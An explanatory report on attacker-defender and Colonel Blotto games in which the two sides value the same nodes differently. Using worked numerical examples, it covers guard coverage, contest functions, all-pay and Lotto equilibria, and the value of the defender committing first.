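# Attacker-defender games in which the two sides value the same node differently

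## The game, and why the two sides value nodes differently

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a contest over things that one side wants to protect and the other wants to damage, capture or disable, such as servers in a company network, substations in an electricity grid, airports or whole cities. Different authors call these things targets, assets or battlefields; this report uses the word nodes. The defender cannot fully protect every node and the attacker cannot strike them all, so each has to choose with the other's choice in mind. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, list Coast Guard patrols, power-grid reserves and anti-poaching rangers among such problems. They trace one large family of these models, the Colonel Blotto games, to work by the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. In a Blotto game, each player divides a budget over several nodes,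 and whoever allocates more to a node wins it.

In the classic version of the game, each node has a single value that both players share. Later work lets the attacker and the defender value the same node differently.

### A game on three nodes

Suppose a company has a customer database, a billing server and a public website. Its security team can watch one of these three nodes at a time, and an attacker can strike one. If the attacker strikes the node the team is watching, the attack fails and nobody gains or loses anything. If the attacker strikes another node i, the attacker gains a_i and the company loses d_i. The list a_1, a_2, a_3 is the attacker's value profile, and d_1, d_2, d_3 is the defender's. Both profiles start as 6, 3, 3.

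The attacker can exploit any predictable choice. If the team always watches the database, the attacker takes the billing server and the company loses 3. If the team moves to the billing server, the attacker goes back to the database and the company loses 6. The team does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it watches the database 60 percent of the time and each of the other nodes 20 percent. The probability of watching node i is called its coverage, c_i. An attack on the database now succeeds 40 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 2.4, and an attack on either of the other nodes succeeds 80 percent of the time, for the same expected gain.

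The attacker can randomise too, with attack probabilities q_i of 0.2 for the database and 0.4 for each of the other nodes. The company then expects to lose 2.4 whichever node its team watches. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In general, when the two sides choose independently, the attacker's expected gain is the sum over all nodes of q_i(1 − c_i)a_i, and the defender's expected loss is the same sum with d_i in place of a_i.

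When the two sides have equal profiles, one side's gain always equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses against every possible response, a guarantee Paarporn and Marden take from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. A company that keeps to 60, 20 and 20 percent loses at most 2.4 on average. Because the limit is on the company's own losses, it holds whatever the attacker wants.

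So far the two sides have moved at the same time. In a commitment game, also called a Stackelberg game, the defender fixes a strategy first and the attacker sees it before choosing. Publishing the 60-20-20 schedule doesn't increase the company's loss here, because the attacker's expected payoff is still 2.4, but revealing where the team is tonight raises the loss to at least 3.

### Unequal nodes, disagreement and ignorance

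In this example, both players value the database twice as much as the website. A game can be zero-sum even when its nodes differ in value. The players disagree when a_i differs from d_i, for instance because the attacker wants attention and values the website most. Disagreement is separate from uncertainty, since a defender may not know which profile the attacker has even when the two profiles coincide.

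| Situation | Defender's values (database, billing, website) | Attacker's values | Does the defender know them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal nodes, no disagreement | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 | Yes |
| Disagreement | 6, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 6 | Yes |
| Different scale only | 6, 3, 3 | 12, 6, 6 | Yes |
| Ignorance | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 or 3, 3, 6 | No |

In the *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), a classroom exercise from the University of Chicago, the two sides value the same targets differently, even though players who have read the rules know both sets of values. The defender spreads 100 units over four targets, and the attacker sees the allocation and picks one target to attack. Under the first scoring rule, the targets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the defender, while the attacker earns 10 points for any success. Under the second, every target is worth 2.5 to the defender, and the attacker earns 4, 8,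 12 or 16, depending on the target.

### When the difference is only one of scale

Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, say that a game has player-specific values if at least one node is worth different amounts to two players. By that definition, an attacker with the profile 12, 6, 6 disagrees with the company about every node. But play does not change, because doubling every a_i doubles the attacker's expected gain from every strategy, so whichever strategy was best before is still best.

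Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change that player's best responses, and so doesn't change the Nash equilibria (Tewolde, 2021, *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*). So if a_i = k·d_i at every node, with the same positive k throughout, the game has the same equilibria as the zero-sum game in which a_i = d_i. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) calls such games "invariant-zero-sum".

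Multiplying all of one side's values by the same factor also leaves its choices unchanged when both sides spread effort over many nodes. *Defensive Resource Allocation in Social Networks* (Masucci and Silva, 2015) studies an incumbent firm defending its customers against a challenger. Each firm divides a fixed advertising budget, and its chance of winning a customer is its share of the total spending on that customer. A rule that turns both sides' effort into a probability of success is called a contest function. Masucci and Silva proved that when the two firms' values are proportional, each firm spends B·v_j/V on customer j, where B is the firm's budget, v_j is the customer's value to the firm and V is the sum of those values. Multiplying every v_j by k also multiplies V by k, so spending stays the same. A firm with values 6, 3, 3 spends half its budget on the first customer and a quarter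 on each of the others, as does a firm with values 12, 6, 6. They also proved that committing first changes nothing when values are proportional, because the game is then equivalent to a zero-sum one. Neither result held when the challenger valued all customers equally but the incumbent valued one half of them more than the other half.

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, first rescale each player's values to add up to 1. This is safe because their players have "use-it-or-lose-it" budgets, meaning unspent resources are worth nothing.

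Without that condition, scale can matter. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) considered an attacker who has an alternative worth K and strikes node i only if a_i times the probability of success exceeds K. If K is 3 in the company's game, an attacker with the profile 6, 3, 3 expects only 2.4 against the 60-20-20 schedule and stays away, while one with 12, 6, 6 expects 4.8 and attacks. Scale also matters for a defender who can keep unspent money, because doubling every d_i makes more protection worth buying. With fixed budgets and no outside option, though, the players really disagree only if the ratios between nodes differ, as when the database is worth twice the website to one side and half the website to the other.

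Tewolde's rule also allows a player's payoffs to shift by any amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. Suppose every attack on the website, foiled or not, lowers the company's payoff by 2 because of bad press. When both sides move at once, this doesn't affect the company's best choice, because its choice can't change where the attacker strikes. If the company commits first, it can steer the attacker away from the website, so it has to take the bad press into account.

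### Why the ratios come apart

Publicity is the reason writers on terrorism raise most readily. Bier cites the risk modeller Gordon Woo, who observed that to inspire al-Qaeda's followers, a strike on America needs a target that people in the Middle East would recognise. On this account, the Statue of Liberty and the Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland may attract attackers out of proportion to the deaths and economic damage an attack would cause.

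Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, give a numerical example of a similar case, using the main airports of ten American urban areas. Their defender values an airport by its departures, so Chicago O'Hare ranks first with 375,000 a year and Los Angeles second with 248,000. Their attacker values an airport by the city's population, perhaps believing that a bigger city brings more publicity, and so prefers Los Angeles. A defender who does not know this and can protect only one airport protects O'Hare and gains nothing. If the attacker shared the defender's values, protecting O'Hare would cut the loss from 375,000 departures to 248,000. The disagreement also helps the defender somewhat, because the attacker passes over the busiest airport even when no airport is protected.

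Criminals value a node for what they can sell or extort, while the victim values it for the work that would stop without it. A hospital might have an archive of old patient records and an appointment system. A thief who resells data would value the archive more, because the appointment system holds little worth selling. The hospital would value the appointment system more, because losing it for a day would cancel operations, while it could do without the archive for weeks. A gang that demands ransom would value the two systems more like the hospital does, because the hospital will pay most to recover what it can least do without.

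Criminals' takings are probably a poor measure of what crime costs everyone else. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Even if the other two thirds earned in proportion, the senders' total would be only about $8 million. Clayton (2020), a co-author, gave the study's headline figures as roughly 10 cents a person for cybercrime in the narrow sense and about $100 a person for defence, and reported that a 2019 repeat found much the same. These totals cover whole categories of crime and include spending on prevention, so they do not give a_i and d_i for any single node.

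Some nodes matter only because they lead to others. A forgotten test machine may hold nothing of interest but still connect to the database. Masucci and Silva make this precise in their marketing model, where customers copy one another's opinions. A customer's "network value" to a firm is the sum of what all customers are worth to that firm, each weighted by the chance that their eventual opinion traces back to the customer being valued. The weights come from the network and are the same for both firms, so if the firms' underlying values are proportional, their network values are too, and the links by themselves create no disagreement. But links can spread an existing disagreement about the database to every machine that leads there. A cruder problem in practice is that a defender who values each machine by its contents will value the test machine at zero, while an attacker looking for a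 way in will not.

The two profiles also differ when one side bears expenses or risks that the other does not. Bier counts the expense and difficulty of mounting an attack as part of what a target is worth to the attacker. A smallpox attack would be catastrophic for the defender, but Bier notes that potential attackers may be unwilling to risk an epidemic in their own communities, which lowers the attack's value to them. If the defender pays for protection as it goes, that money does not pass to the attacker, so the game is no longer zero-sum even with a_i = d_i at every node.

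The value of d_i also depends on whose losses it includes. When a substation fails, the power company loses sales, while the hospitals and factories it supplies may lose much more. Juhan Lepassaar, executive director of the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, told Professional Security that a disruption at one end "can have a ripple effect across the supply chain". An attacker who wants disruption will count all of these losses, including those that an owner looking only at its own accounts would leave out. A government defending the same substation would have a different profile from the company's.

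Bier shows that private owners can spend too much or too little on protection. When protecting one site pushes the attacker towards a neighbour's, separate owners together spend more than a single defender would, because each tries to shift the risk to the others. When protection also benefits others, as when one computer's security stops a virus from spreading, owners are tempted to rely on other people's protection and spend too little on their own.

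Bier and Gutfraind add that the two sides may also value nodes differently because the attacker does not know which ones matter to the defender. Better information would remove that difference, but it would not change the mind of an attacker who wants a famous target.

### The case for equal profiles, and Bier's objection

Although the two sides have many reasons to value nodes differently, early security models gave them the same valuations. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, proposed applying wartime operations research methods, including game theory, to terrorism risk insurance. According to Bier, Major's model gives attackers and defenders the same valuations. In an example from *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), a city has fewer security teams than subway stations, and terrorists attack several stations at once.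 The terrorists value each station as much as the city does.

Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School defended this kind of modelling as prudent. They argued that civilian planners have little experience in judging which attacks are likely, so they should prepare for the worst possible attack. That means assuming terrorists will do as much damage as they can and have all the information they need. If the terrorists turn out to know less, or carry out their plan badly, the defender "can suffer no worse".

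Equal profiles also make computation easier. Bichler and Ghosh point out that fast algorithms exist for the two-player Blotto game with common values, but depend on the two players' payoffs adding up to a constant. For games with many players, each with its own values, they proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their proof needs many players, so it does not settle how hard the two-player game becomes when values differ, though that game loses the constant sum on which the fast algorithms rely.

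Bier objected that it is unrealistic to assume both sides value each node equally. The assumption would be right if attackers cared only about hurting the defender, but they also care about propaganda, their own costs, and things the defender "may not even fully comprehend". Bier let the attacker's value a_i differ from the defender's value d_i, and made the defender uncertain about the attacker's values. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) sets out this approach in full.

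An example from Bier and Gutfraind helps show how far the prudence argument holds. Three nodes are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender and 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker. The defender can make one node invulnerable, and the attacker sees which. If the defender assumes equal values and protects the first node, the attacker takes the second and the defender loses 5. If the defender knows the attacker's real values and protects the second node, the attacker takes the third and the defender loses only 1. But if the defender protects the second node and the attacker in fact shares the defender's values, the attacker takes the first node and the defender loses 10.

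Brown and colleagues were right that planning for the worst limits the damage, but here it means losing 5 instead of 1. Whether to accept that extra loss depends on how far the defender trusts its knowledge of the attacker. Assuming equal profiles is much less reliable for predicting where an attack will fall.

A conservative defence is sometimes optimal even when the two sides value nodes differently. Bier and Gutfraind proved that, in their model, the defender should protect the most valuable nodes as long as the attacker ranks the nodes in the same order, even if the ratios between their values differ. Zhai, Peng and Zhuang (2019), in *Defender–Attacker Games with Asymmetric Player Utilities*, modelled a defender who cares whether a system survives and an attacker who cares how many of its parts are destroyed. In that model, the conservative defence was still optimal when the contest intensity,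 a measure of how sharply extra effort shifts the odds, was below one.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Results like these are proofs about players who have the stated values and pursue them without error. They don't show that any actual attacker has those values. Laboratory experiments can test whether people pursue given values without error. The experimenter sets how much each side values each node by paying participants accordingly, then checks how close their play comes to the equilibrium. Because the experimenter chooses the values, these experiments reveal little about what terrorists or thieves want.

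Computed case studies estimate how much a given disagreement would matter in a real network. The airport calculation, for example, uses real data on departures and populations, but Bier and Gutfraind assumed the attacker's preference for large cities. Only field records, such as logs of real incidents, show what attackers chose, and they are hard to interpret. An attacker may have struck a website because they valued it highly or just because nobody was guarding it, and an attack that good protection deterred leaves no record.

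## Equilibrium when both profiles are known and both sides move at once

When each side knows both value profiles but must choose before seeing the other's move, the equilibrium depends on how protection works. If a guard stops every attack on the node it watches, the defender's coverage depends on the attacker's values and not on the defender's own. If protection means spending more or less at each node, the defender's own values matter a great deal.

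### Two nodes and one guard

A defender has one guard for two nodes, and the attacker strikes one node. The payoffs are as in the company's game, and again either side can exploit a predictable opponent, so both have to randomise.

The attacker will randomise only if both nodes offer the same expected gain:

(1 − c_1)a_1 = (1 − c_2)a_2

With one guard, c_1 + c_2 = 1, and solving gives c_1 = a_1/(a_1 + a_2). The defender will randomise only if its expected loss is the same wherever the guard stands. That loss is q_2d_2 with the guard at node 1 and q_1d_1 with the guard at node 2. Setting these equal gives q_1 = d_2/(d_1 + d_2).

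The defender spends more time at the node the attacker values more, and the attacker strikes less often at the node the defender values more. Neither side's values affect its own strategy.

Suppose a defender values nodes 1 and 2 at 8 and 2, and an attacker values them at 3 and 6. In equilibrium, the defender guards node 1 a third of the time and node 2 two thirds of the time, although node 1 is worth four times as much to the defender. The attacker strikes node 1 with probability 0.2 and node 2 with probability 0.8. The defender expects to lose 1.6, and the attacker expects to gain 2.

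If the attacker instead has the defender's values, 8 and 2, coverage moves to 0.8 and 0.2, but the attack probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.8 and the defender still expects to lose 1.6. These attack probabilities make the defender indifferent about where the guard stands, so its expected loss is the same as if the guard were always at node 1. That loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which doesn't depend on the attacker's values. Attacks succeed 40 percent of the time in the first case and 68 percent in the second, but in the second case nearly all the successes fall on the node worth only 2.

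A weakness of this equilibrium is that the attacker, with values 3 and 6, gains 2 from either node and so has no incentive to keep to its probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If it always struck node 1, it would still gain 2, but the defender would lose 5.33 on average. A defender who ignored the attacker's values and covered nodes 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would lose 1.6 on average, the same as in equilibrium, whichever node the attacker chose. On these numbers, the defender gains nothing from knowing what the attacker wants, which favours the prudent planning that Brown and colleagues recommended.

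### Many nodes, some of them left uncovered

The same reasoning works for any number of nodes. Every covered node must give the attacker the same expected gain, v, so c_i = 1 − v/a_i. If k nodes share one guard, their coverage adds up to 1, so v = (k − 1)/Σ(1/a_i), where the sum is over those k nodes. A node worth less than v to the attacker gets no coverage, because the attacker would not strike it even if it were unguarded. The attacker strikes covered node i with probability q_i proportional to 1/d_i, and the defender's expected loss is (k − 1)/Σ(1/d_i), summed over the same nodes.

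In the company's game, for example, if the attacker's profile is 3, 3, 6, the security team watches the website 60 percent of the time and each of the other nodes 20 percent. The company still expects to lose 2.4.

The attacker's values affect the defender's loss only by determining which nodes are in play. Suppose the two-node example gains a third node, worth 20 to the defender and 1 to the attacker. Because 1 is less than v, which is 2, the attacker never strikes the new node, the defender never guards it, and the defender's loss stays at 1.6. In this case, knowing the attacker's values does help the defender. A defender who planned for the worst would divide the guard between the nodes worth 8 and 20, and could guarantee only a loss of no more than 5.71. This attacker would respond by striking the unguarded node, and the defender would lose 2 instead of 1.6.

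Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved a much more general version of these results. They allowed several guards, restrictions on which nodes one guard can cover together, and nonzero payoffs when an attack fails. They replace the defender's payoffs with the opposite of the attacker's and solve the resulting zero-sum game. The defender has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, namely those that minimize the attacker's best available gain. Multiplying each zero-sum attack probability by a_i/d_i and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the attack probabilities of the original game. In the example where the defender values the nodes at 8 and 2 and the attacker values them at 3 and 6, the zero-sum probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 become 0.2 and 0.8.

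The attacker therefore needs to know the defender's values to play its equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues consider that assumption hard to justify in practice, but the defender's equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on the defender's own values. They also proved that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

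Interchangeability is normally a feature of zero-sum games, but these games are neither zero-sum nor equivalent to zero-sum games. If an attacker switches from a heavily guarded, sensitive node to an unguarded one that the defender hardly cares about, both sides can gain. The results also depend on the attacker striking one node at a time, and many of them fail when it can strike several.

When the two sides agree on what each node is worth, the uncovered nodes are the least valuable ones. *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) studies monitoring software that watches only some machines in a network, assuming that the attacker gains as much from a successful attack as the defender loses. In this model, rational attackers concentrate on a "sensible target set" of valuable machines, while the rest are "self-secured" because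 they aren't worth attacking even if nobody monitors them. When the two sides' values differ, the attacker's ranking determines which nodes are safe in this way, and these can include a node whose loss would be ruinous to the defender.

### When each side pays for its effort

Much security spending is a matter of degree, unlike the choice of whether to post a guard. A firm chooses how much to spend on securing a server, an intruder chooses how much to spend on breaking in, and each side's chances improve as it spends more relative to the other. Suppose there is one node, the attacker spends x, the defender spends y, and the attack succeeds with probability x/(x + y). This is the lottery contest function, which Masucci and Silva used in their advertising model. Here, though, neither side has a fixed budget, and each side's spending is subtracted from its payoff.

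The attacker maximises a·x/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit of effort brings in exactly one unit of expected gain, which happens when a·y/(x + y)² = 1. The defender minimises d·x/(x + y) + y, and the corresponding condition is d·x/(x + y)² = 1. Together the two conditions imply x/y = a/d, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. Substituting back gives:

- attacker's effort: x = a²d/(a + d)²
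- defender's effort: y = ad²/(a + d)²
- probability that the attack succeeds: a/(a + d)

If the node is worth a = 3 to the attacker and d = 6 to the defender, the attacker spends 0.67, the defender spends 1.33, and the attack succeeds a third of the time. If d rises to 12, the defender's spending rises to 1.92 and the attacker's falls to 0.48, so the attack succeeds a fifth of the time.

Suppose the defender values nodes 1 and 2 at 8 and 2, the attacker values them at 3 and 6, and they fight a separate lottery contest at each node. The defender spends 1.59 on node 1 and 0.38 on node 2, so about 81 percent of its spending goes to the node it values more. If the attacker's values change to 8 and 2, that share falls only to 80 percent. In the guard game, by contrast, the same change raises the defender's coverage of node 1 from 33 percent to 80 percent.

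The difference comes from diminishing returns. In the guard game, an extra hour at node i saves the defender q_id_i no matter how many hours the guard already spends there, so the defender has no preferred split. Only the need to keep the attacker indifferent determines the coverage. In the lottery contest, each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, so each side has a single best level of effort, which rises with its own stake.

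Fixed budgets don't remove this effect, but they make spending on each node depend on the other nodes. Suppose the two firms in Masucci and Silva's model have equal budgets and compete for two customers. The challenger values the customers equally, while the incumbent values the first three times as much as the second. Under the model's equilibrium conditions, the incumbent spends about 77 percent of its budget on the first customer, slightly more than the 75 percent it would spend if the challenger shared its values. The challenger spends about 52 percent of its budget on the first customer, despite valuing both equally.

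Whether a player ignores any nodes depends on the contest function. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) compares two such functions in a game where both sides have budgets, pay for what they use, and agree on each node's weight. When the attacker's chance of success is its share of the total effectiveness, as in the lottery contest, both sides spend something on every node. When the chance is the attack's effectiveness multiplied by the defence's ineffectiveness, both concentrate on the more valuable nodes, and the attacker strikes at least as many as the defender protects. The two sides can pay different prices for effort, which has much the same effect as valuing the nodes differently, because each side compares a node's value with the cost of fighting for it.

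### When the larger effort wins

Under the all-pay rule, the side that spends more at a node always wins it, and the loser doesn't get its money back. The name comes from auctions in which every bidder pays. Predictable spending fails here too, because the opponent could either spend slightly more or save its money.

If the larger of the two values is H and the smaller is L, then in equilibrium the high-value side chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and L. The low-value side spends nothing with probability 1 − L/H and otherwise also chooses uniformly between 0 and L. This is stable because each side is indifferent among the efforts in that range. If the low-value side spends x, it wins with probability x/L, so its expected gain of x equals its effort and its net gain is zero. The high-value side has an expected net gain of H − L at every effort in the range.

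The table compares the two rules for a node worth 6 to the defender. The efforts under the all-pay rule are averages.

| Attacker's value | Lottery: attacker's effort | Lottery: defender's effort | Lottery: attack succeeds | All-pay: attacker's effort | All-pay: defender's effort | All-pay: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
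| 12 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 67% | 3 | 1.5 | 75% |

Under both rules, the defender spends the most when the attacker values the node as much as the defender does. As the attacker's value rises, total spending in the lottery contest rises from 2 to 3 to 4. Under the all-pay rule, total spending rises from 2.25 to 6 and then falls to 4.5, because a defender who values the node less than the attacker does often spends nothing.

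Lillethun and Sharma (2024), in *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, used this rule to model conflict between two countries. The outcome depends on each side's "effective value", which is its stake divided by its cost of effort, adjusted for the shape of the network. Suppose m entry points lead into the same cluster of linked systems. The attacker needs to get through only one and picks it at random, while a defender who invests at all has to invest in every one. The defender's effective value is therefore its stake divided by both m and its cost of effort.

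For example, suppose a cluster is worth 12 to the defender and 4 to the attacker, however many entry points it has, and effort costs both the same. With one entry point, the attacker stays out two thirds of the time. With three, the effective values are both 4 and neither side ever stays out. With six, the defender's effective value is 2, and the defender leaves the cluster undefended half the time.

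Lillethun and Sharma suggest that this could explain the rise of cyberwarfare. They argue that the defender of critical infrastructure usually has the higher effective value, so cheaper attacks bring the two values closer together and both sides spend more. Where the attacker already has the higher value, cheaper attacks reduce spending, so better attack technology need not intensify a conflict. Their explanation for cyberwarfare comes from the model, not from figures on what countries spend.

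### Fixed budgets and winner-take-all nodes

Blotto and Lotto games combine the all-pay rule's winner-take-all nodes with budgets that have no value if unspent, so the only reason to hold back effort at one node is to use it at another. A Colonel Blotto game requires each side to stay within its budget every time it plays, while a General Lotto game requires this only on average, which makes the mathematics much easier.

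Kovenock and Roberson solved the General Lotto game completely for players who value the nodes differently. In their solution, λ_A and λ_D are the values to the attacker and the defender of one more unit of budget. At each node, the two sides behave as if they were in an all-pay contest that is worth a_i/λ_A to the attacker and d_i/λ_D to the defender. Where a_i/d_i is greater than λ_A/λ_D, the attacker is the high-value side and the defender sometimes sends nothing. Where it is smaller, the roles are reversed. λ_A and λ_D are set so that each side's expected spending equals its budget.

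When the two profiles are equal, only one pair of shadow prices satisfies the equilibrium conditions. When they differ, several pairs can, and the resulting equilibria can have very different payoffs. In Kovenock and Roberson's example, the budgets are equal and each side's values add up to 1. A tenth of the nodes are worth the same to both sides. Half of the remaining nodes are worth nine times as much to the attacker as to the defender, and the other half are worth nine times as much to the defender as to the attacker.

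This game has five equilibria. In one, each side wins nodes worth 0.82 to it, compared with 0.5 if their values were identical, because the two sides mostly avoid competing for the same nodes. At a node the attacker values highly, the defender sends nothing eight times out of nine. In a second equilibrium the attacker wins 0.93 and the defender 0.54, and in a third they win 0.87 and 0.76. The remaining two are the second and third with the roles swapped.

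Disagreement leaves both sides better off in all five equilibria, but the defender's share ranges from 0.54 to 0.93, and the two sides' values don't determine which share it gets. Kovenock and Roberson showed that multiple equilibria persist under small changes to all of the chosen numbers. This makes the outcome harder to predict than in the guard game, where every equilibrium gives the attacker the same payoff and the strategies are interchangeable.

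A Lotto equilibrium carries over to the Blotto game if each player can coordinate its random allocations so that they always add up to its budget. Kovenock and Roberson proved that this is possible when there are enough nodes of each kind, meaning nodes with the same pair of values. Their condition requires more nodes of a kind when the effective values there are more lopsided. For the equilibrium in which each side wins 0.82, it requires at least 18 nodes that the attacker prizes and 18 that the defender prizes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may be enough. A Lotto equilibrium cannot carry over if it sometimes has a player send more than its budget to a single node. This can happen even when the budgets are equal, if the two profiles are far enough apart. Kovenock and Roberson left open the cases where it does.

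Even when both sides value each node equally, the Blotto game took a long time to solve. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry) solves it for nodes of unequal value and players with unequal budgets, but only if there are at least three nodes of each value, or more if the budgets are very unequal.

All of these equilibria are mixed. In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020) show why fixed allocations cannot form an equilibrium when budgets are equal and there are three or more equally valuable nodes. If one side's allocation is predictable, the other can abandon a node where that side has sent resources, put its whole budget into the remaining nodes and win them all.

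Pure equilibria, in which neither side randomises, can exist when the players value the nodes differently. Suppose each side has two indivisible units and there are three nodes, worth 1, 1 and 8 to the attacker and 8, 1 and 1 to the defender. Each side puts one unit on its favourite node and one on the middle node. Each wins its favourite and has an even chance of winning the middle one, so its expected payoff is 8.5, and neither could do better by changing its own allocation. Rafael Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer identified pure equilibria for games of this type with indivisible units. Schwartz and colleagues describe earlier work that characterises when pure equilibria exist and gives an algorithm for finding them.

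A computer may be able to find an equilibrium even when there is no formula for it. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, gave an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria when the players differ in both budgets and values, provided the game is sufficiently symmetric. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, gave an efficient approximation method for any budgets and any number of nodes, but it requires common values. When values differ, they can compute an exact equilibrium quickly only under a condition identified by Perchet et al. There is still no general efficient method for two-player games with different values that fail this condition.

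Bichler and Ghosh's hardness result for many players with their own values holds even if each player has only three units to allocate. A pure equilibrium is easy to compute if each player has one unit, and the case of two units is open.

Vié (2021) instead searched for good strategies numerically in *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*. The algorithm started from random allocations, combined the most successful ones, and made random changes until it found no profitable change. It reproduced the known equilibrium of the symmetric game. A side with fewer resources learned to concentrate them on the nodes it valued most, and when the two sides valued nodes differently, each developed strategies to counter the other's priorities.

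A search of this kind can't prove that it has found an equilibrium, because it tests only the alternatives it generates. Restricting allocations to a grid of round numbers can also exclude profitable alternatives. Bichler and Ghosh constructed a two-node game with common values in which, even on arbitrarily fine grids, one player can gain a twelfth of the total value by moving from an exact equilibrium of the restricted game to an allocation between the grid points.

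## When the defender commits first and the attacker watches

Suppose the defender who values nodes 1 and 2 at 8 and 2 now has to fix its coverage probabilities in advance, and the attacker, who values the nodes at 3 and 6, learns them before choosing a target. The defender should still guard node 1 a third of the time and node 2 two thirds of the time, and the attacker still gains 2 on average from striking either node. When both sides moved at once, the attacker struck node 1 a fifth of the time and the defender lost 1.6 on average. If the attacker now always strikes node 2, the defender loses only 0.67 on average, because a third of the attacks succeed and it loses 2 each time one does.

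The attacker learns the defender's probabilities, but not where the guard will be at the time of the attack. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual justification that an attacker can watch the defender many times before acting and work out how often it takes each action. Such an attacker only has to compare its own expected gains, so it doesn't need to know the defender's values. The defender does need to know the attacker's values, because it has to predict the attacker's choice.

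The commitment also has to be binding, because once the attacker has chosen node 2, the defender would rather guard node 2 all the time and lose nothing. An attacker who expected that switch would attack node 1 instead.

### Where the gain comes from

If the defender guards node 1 less than a third of the time, the attacker prefers node 1 and the defender loses more than 5.33. Above a third, the attacker prefers node 2, and the loss rises from 0.67 towards 2 as the defender guards node 2 less. The defender does best by guarding node 1 a third of the time, the point at which the attacker switches nodes.

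The same thing happens with more nodes. The attacker's expected gain, v, is the same at every covered node, so an attack on node i succeeds with probability v/a_i, and the defender loses v·d_i/a_i on average. The defender therefore wants the attack to be on the covered node where d_i/a_i is lowest. When both sides move at once, the attacker spreads its attacks over all the covered nodes, and the defender's loss is an average of these amounts. By committing first, the defender can reduce its loss to the lowest of them.

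The average equals the lowest only when d_i/a_i is the same at every node, that is, when the two profiles are equal or differ only in scale. The whole gain from moving first in this game therefore comes from disagreement over the nodes' relative values. The table shows this for a defender with values 8 and 2, who loses 1.6 in every row if both sides move at once.

| Attacker's values | Coverage of nodes 1 and 2 | Node the attacker strikes | Defender's loss after committing |
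|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 1 | 95%, 5% | 1 | 0.38 |
| 8, 2 | 80%, 20% | Either | 1.6 |
| 6, 3 | 67%, 33% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3, 6 | 33%, 67% | 2 | 0.67 |

The defender steers the attack towards the node with the higher ratio of attacker's value to defender's value. This is usually a node the defender can spare, but in the top row it is the one the defender values more. The attacker values node 1 so highly that it will attack there even with a success rate below 5 percent, and the defender is willing to accept an attack at those odds.

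In the company's game from the start of the report, the company lost 2.4 to an attacker with the profile 3, 3, 6 when both sides moved at once. If the company commits to watching the website 60 percent of the time and each of the other nodes 20 percent, and the attacker attacks the website, the company's loss falls to 1.2. The attacker expects to gain 2.4 in both cases. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) gives formulas for the equilibrium protection and attack strategies in a game of this kind, for general numbers of assets and defensive resources.

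When the attacker and defender place the same value on each node, the game is zero-sum and the defender gains nothing by committing first. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best mixed strategy to commit to in a zero-sum game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

A well-chosen commitment to a mixed strategy also cannot hurt the defender when the values differ, because the defender could always commit to its Nash strategy and leave the attacker with the same best responses. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash payoffs in the simultaneous game. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, call the size of the benefit from committing the "value of mixed commitment". Committing to a fixed position,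 however, can hurt the defender, as it did in the company's game.

### Which way the attacker breaks a tie

The defender's loss of 0.67 depends on how the attacker breaks ties. At the best coverage the attacker is indifferent, and if it struck node 1 instead, the defender would lose 5.33. Most researchers assume that an indifferent attacker picks the node that is best for the defender, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker picks the node that is worst for the defender.

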